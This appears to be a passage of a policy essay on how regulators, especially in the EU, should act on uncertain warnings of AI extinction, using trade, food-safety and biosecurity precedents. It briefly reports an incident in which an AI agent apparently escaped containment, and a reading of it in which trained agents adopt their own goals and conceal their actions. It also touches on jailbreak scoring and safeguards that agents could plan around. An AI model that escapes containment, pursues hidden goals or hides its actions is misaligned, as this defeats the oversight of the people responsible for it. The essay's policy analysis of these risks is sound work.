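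Much of what advocates ask for does not depend on how likely they think extinction is. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the campaigning Future of Life Institute, summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million could agree, because companies might also misreport the risk of an ordinary cyberattack. The signatories also urge the Commission to be ready to go as far as fines and removal from the market, a demand that needs much more evidence.

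Superforecasters have no stake in the outcome and a proven record, though not on questions like this one. Independence does not make up for missing data, as Gryphon's report on laboratory accidents showed. The forecasters' skill is better suited to questions that will be answered soon, such as whether a company will report another break-in within a year. If they did well on those, a regulator would have some reason to listen to them about the next step in the argument, but little reason to do so about the last step.

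### What tests and incidents add

A warning becomes more than conjecture when there is evidence for its separate steps. Bengio, speaking for the UN panel, named three conditions for losing control of an AI system: it has a goal its makers did not intend, it is capable of pursuing that goal, and its environment allows it to. He said all three were present together in the break-in at Hugging Face, in a real system rather than a laboratory.

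Like the rat study of virginiamycin, the Hugging Face incident gives a regulator some evidence for the early steps of a path to catastrophe. People stopped the system in that incident, so it gives no evidence for the later steps, in which people try to stop a system and fail, and the harm then spreads to most of humanity.

How far an incident should change a regulator's mind depends on how much more likely it was under the pessimists' theory than under the optimists'. In the ten-expert example, the precaution was worth taking if the pessimists' theory had at least a 9.5 percent chance of being right. Suppose a regulator initially gives that theory a 5 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 19. If the incident was three times as likely under the pessimists' theory, the odds become 3 to 19, a probability of about 14 percent, and the regulator should act. If it was equally likely under both theories,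 the probability stays at 5 percent.

The UN panel describes two readings of the incident that correspond to these cases. The "default interpretation" is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity, which could happen whether or not advanced AI threatens humanity. The more serious reading is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. Experts who disagree about extinction will probably disagree about this too, but the dispute is much smaller, and researchers can investigate it, for example by training several agents with different methods, putting them in equally weak enclosures and counting how many try to get out.

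Unlike incidents, controlled evaluations allow this sort of comparison. Their weakness is that companies run most of them. The NIH was in a similar position when it decided which of its own grants needed outside review. In its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, the Commission relies on the companies to list every breach of containment, but they cannot list breaches they did not notice. Outside evaluators with access to the models could repeat a sample of the tests so that the Commission can judge whether to trust the rest.

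### Whether governments have a duty to act

The trade and antibiotics rulings allowed governments to act on uncertain warnings. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, go further and argue that international law already obliges governments to regulate AI because of the threat of extinction.

Some argue that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and so binds states even without a treaty on AI. They combine it with the right to life, which requires a state to protect people as well as refrain from killing them. Many experts warn of a non-trivial chance that AI will cause human extinction. On a precautionary reading of that right, a state may not wait for certainty about such a threat, so it has a duty to regulate now.

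It is unclear whether the precautionary principle is part of general international law. The WTO's judges declined to decide this in 1998, and the panel in the GMO dispute avoided the question in 2006. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend in that direction but did not say that the principle was already part of that law.

The right to life has limits too. The UN's Human Rights Committee asks states to respond to "reasonably foreseeable" threats from private persons with measures that do not impose disproportionate burdens. A survey median shows that many researchers foresee some chance of extinction, but not that the chance is more than conjecture. A government could also reply that halting AI research would itself cause deaths by delaying new medicines.

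Being allowed to act on a minority estimate is also different from being required to. In the asbestos case, the WTO's judges let France choose which scientific opinion to follow because the choice belonged to the government. A court that ordered a reluctant government to follow a minority estimate would be making that choice itself. The precedents therefore support precaution but count against Druzin, Boute and Ramsden on this point.

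The argument is stronger if the duty is modest. The Rio Declaration calls only for cost-effective measures, and a state that did nothing about a danger that many qualified people take seriously would have trouble defending itself. But a duty to study and monitor would leave most of the dispute unresolved, and the EU could claim it already complies.

### Lessons from the earlier disputes

The EPA's study of fine particles, which kept its 12 experts' answers separate, is the best model for reporting probabilities. AI surveys could publish every answer next to the exact question, and add long interviews with a dozen people chosen to cover the range of opinion. But the EPA's experts were interpreting the same measurements of deaths that happen every year, whereas respondents to an AI survey have no measurements of extinction to interpret. A chart of their answers may therefore look more scientific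 than it is. The study is also a precedent only for informing officials, not for forcing them to act.

EFSA's handling of bisphenol A is a reason for the EU's AI panel to record dissents and the grounds for them. A 30 to 30 vote on a dangerous model would be important news, but under the present rules the public might never hear of it. Toxicologists argue mostly about studies that anyone can read, whereas a dissent about an AI model may depend on trade secrets or on details that would help an attacker. The American biosecurity board faced this problem with bird flu. The panel could send the full dissent to the AI Office and publish a shorter version. It should not expect too much from a recorded dissent, since the dissenter on baby bottles also had two governments on the same side and a cheap remedy.

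British ministers refused small precautions against mad cow disease partly because they feared each one would lead to a larger one. If they had decided beforehand which findings called for which measures, they would have had less reason for that fear. In June 2026, American officials treated Mythos as the threshold above which a model needed their approval, but companies could not have looked up that threshold in advance.

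Anthropic has since proposed a scale for jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. They would score each jailbreak on how much it adds to what other tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first measure, according to Anthropic's account of its tests. Officials could attach a response to each level, but they should not leave the scale to the companies, just as the biologists at Asilomar should not have had the final say on their own experiments.

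Fixed thresholds are harder to justify for AI than for cattle because AI models change much more from one year to the next. A test that separates safe models from dangerous ones this year may not work next year. The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations measures computing power, which is only loosely related to danger, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less computing power. The UN panel also doubts that today's safeguards will work once agents can understand them and plan around them, and the same may be true of tests. Regulators therefore need some power to act on dangers that the thresholds don't cover, which restores part of the discretion that thresholds take away.

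The clearest precedent for disclosing stakes is the second hormones ruling, which faulted a panel for using advisers who had a stake in defending their own committee. The ruling is harder to follow in AI because many of the people who understand the most advanced systems have worked for the companies, taken grants from the companies' critics or campaigned publicly for one side. A panel without any of them might know too little to be useful. Disclosure mainly helps a regulator decide which claims to check first, and doesn't settle how much to discount an opinion. It should apply to sceptics as much as to people who warn of risks.

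Kenya's ban on GM food had no review date, and it stayed in force for many years after the study behind it lost credibility. The June order had no review date either, but it ended quickly because a large company and its customers wanted it to. A restriction that mostly hurts less powerful people could last much longer. However, Kenya can start importing maize again whenever it likes, while a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, can never recall the copies. If a restriction on publishing weights expired automatically, the company might publish them before the evidence was in. For irreversible steps, officials should have to review the restriction by a set date and publish their reasons, and the restriction should stay in force until they do.
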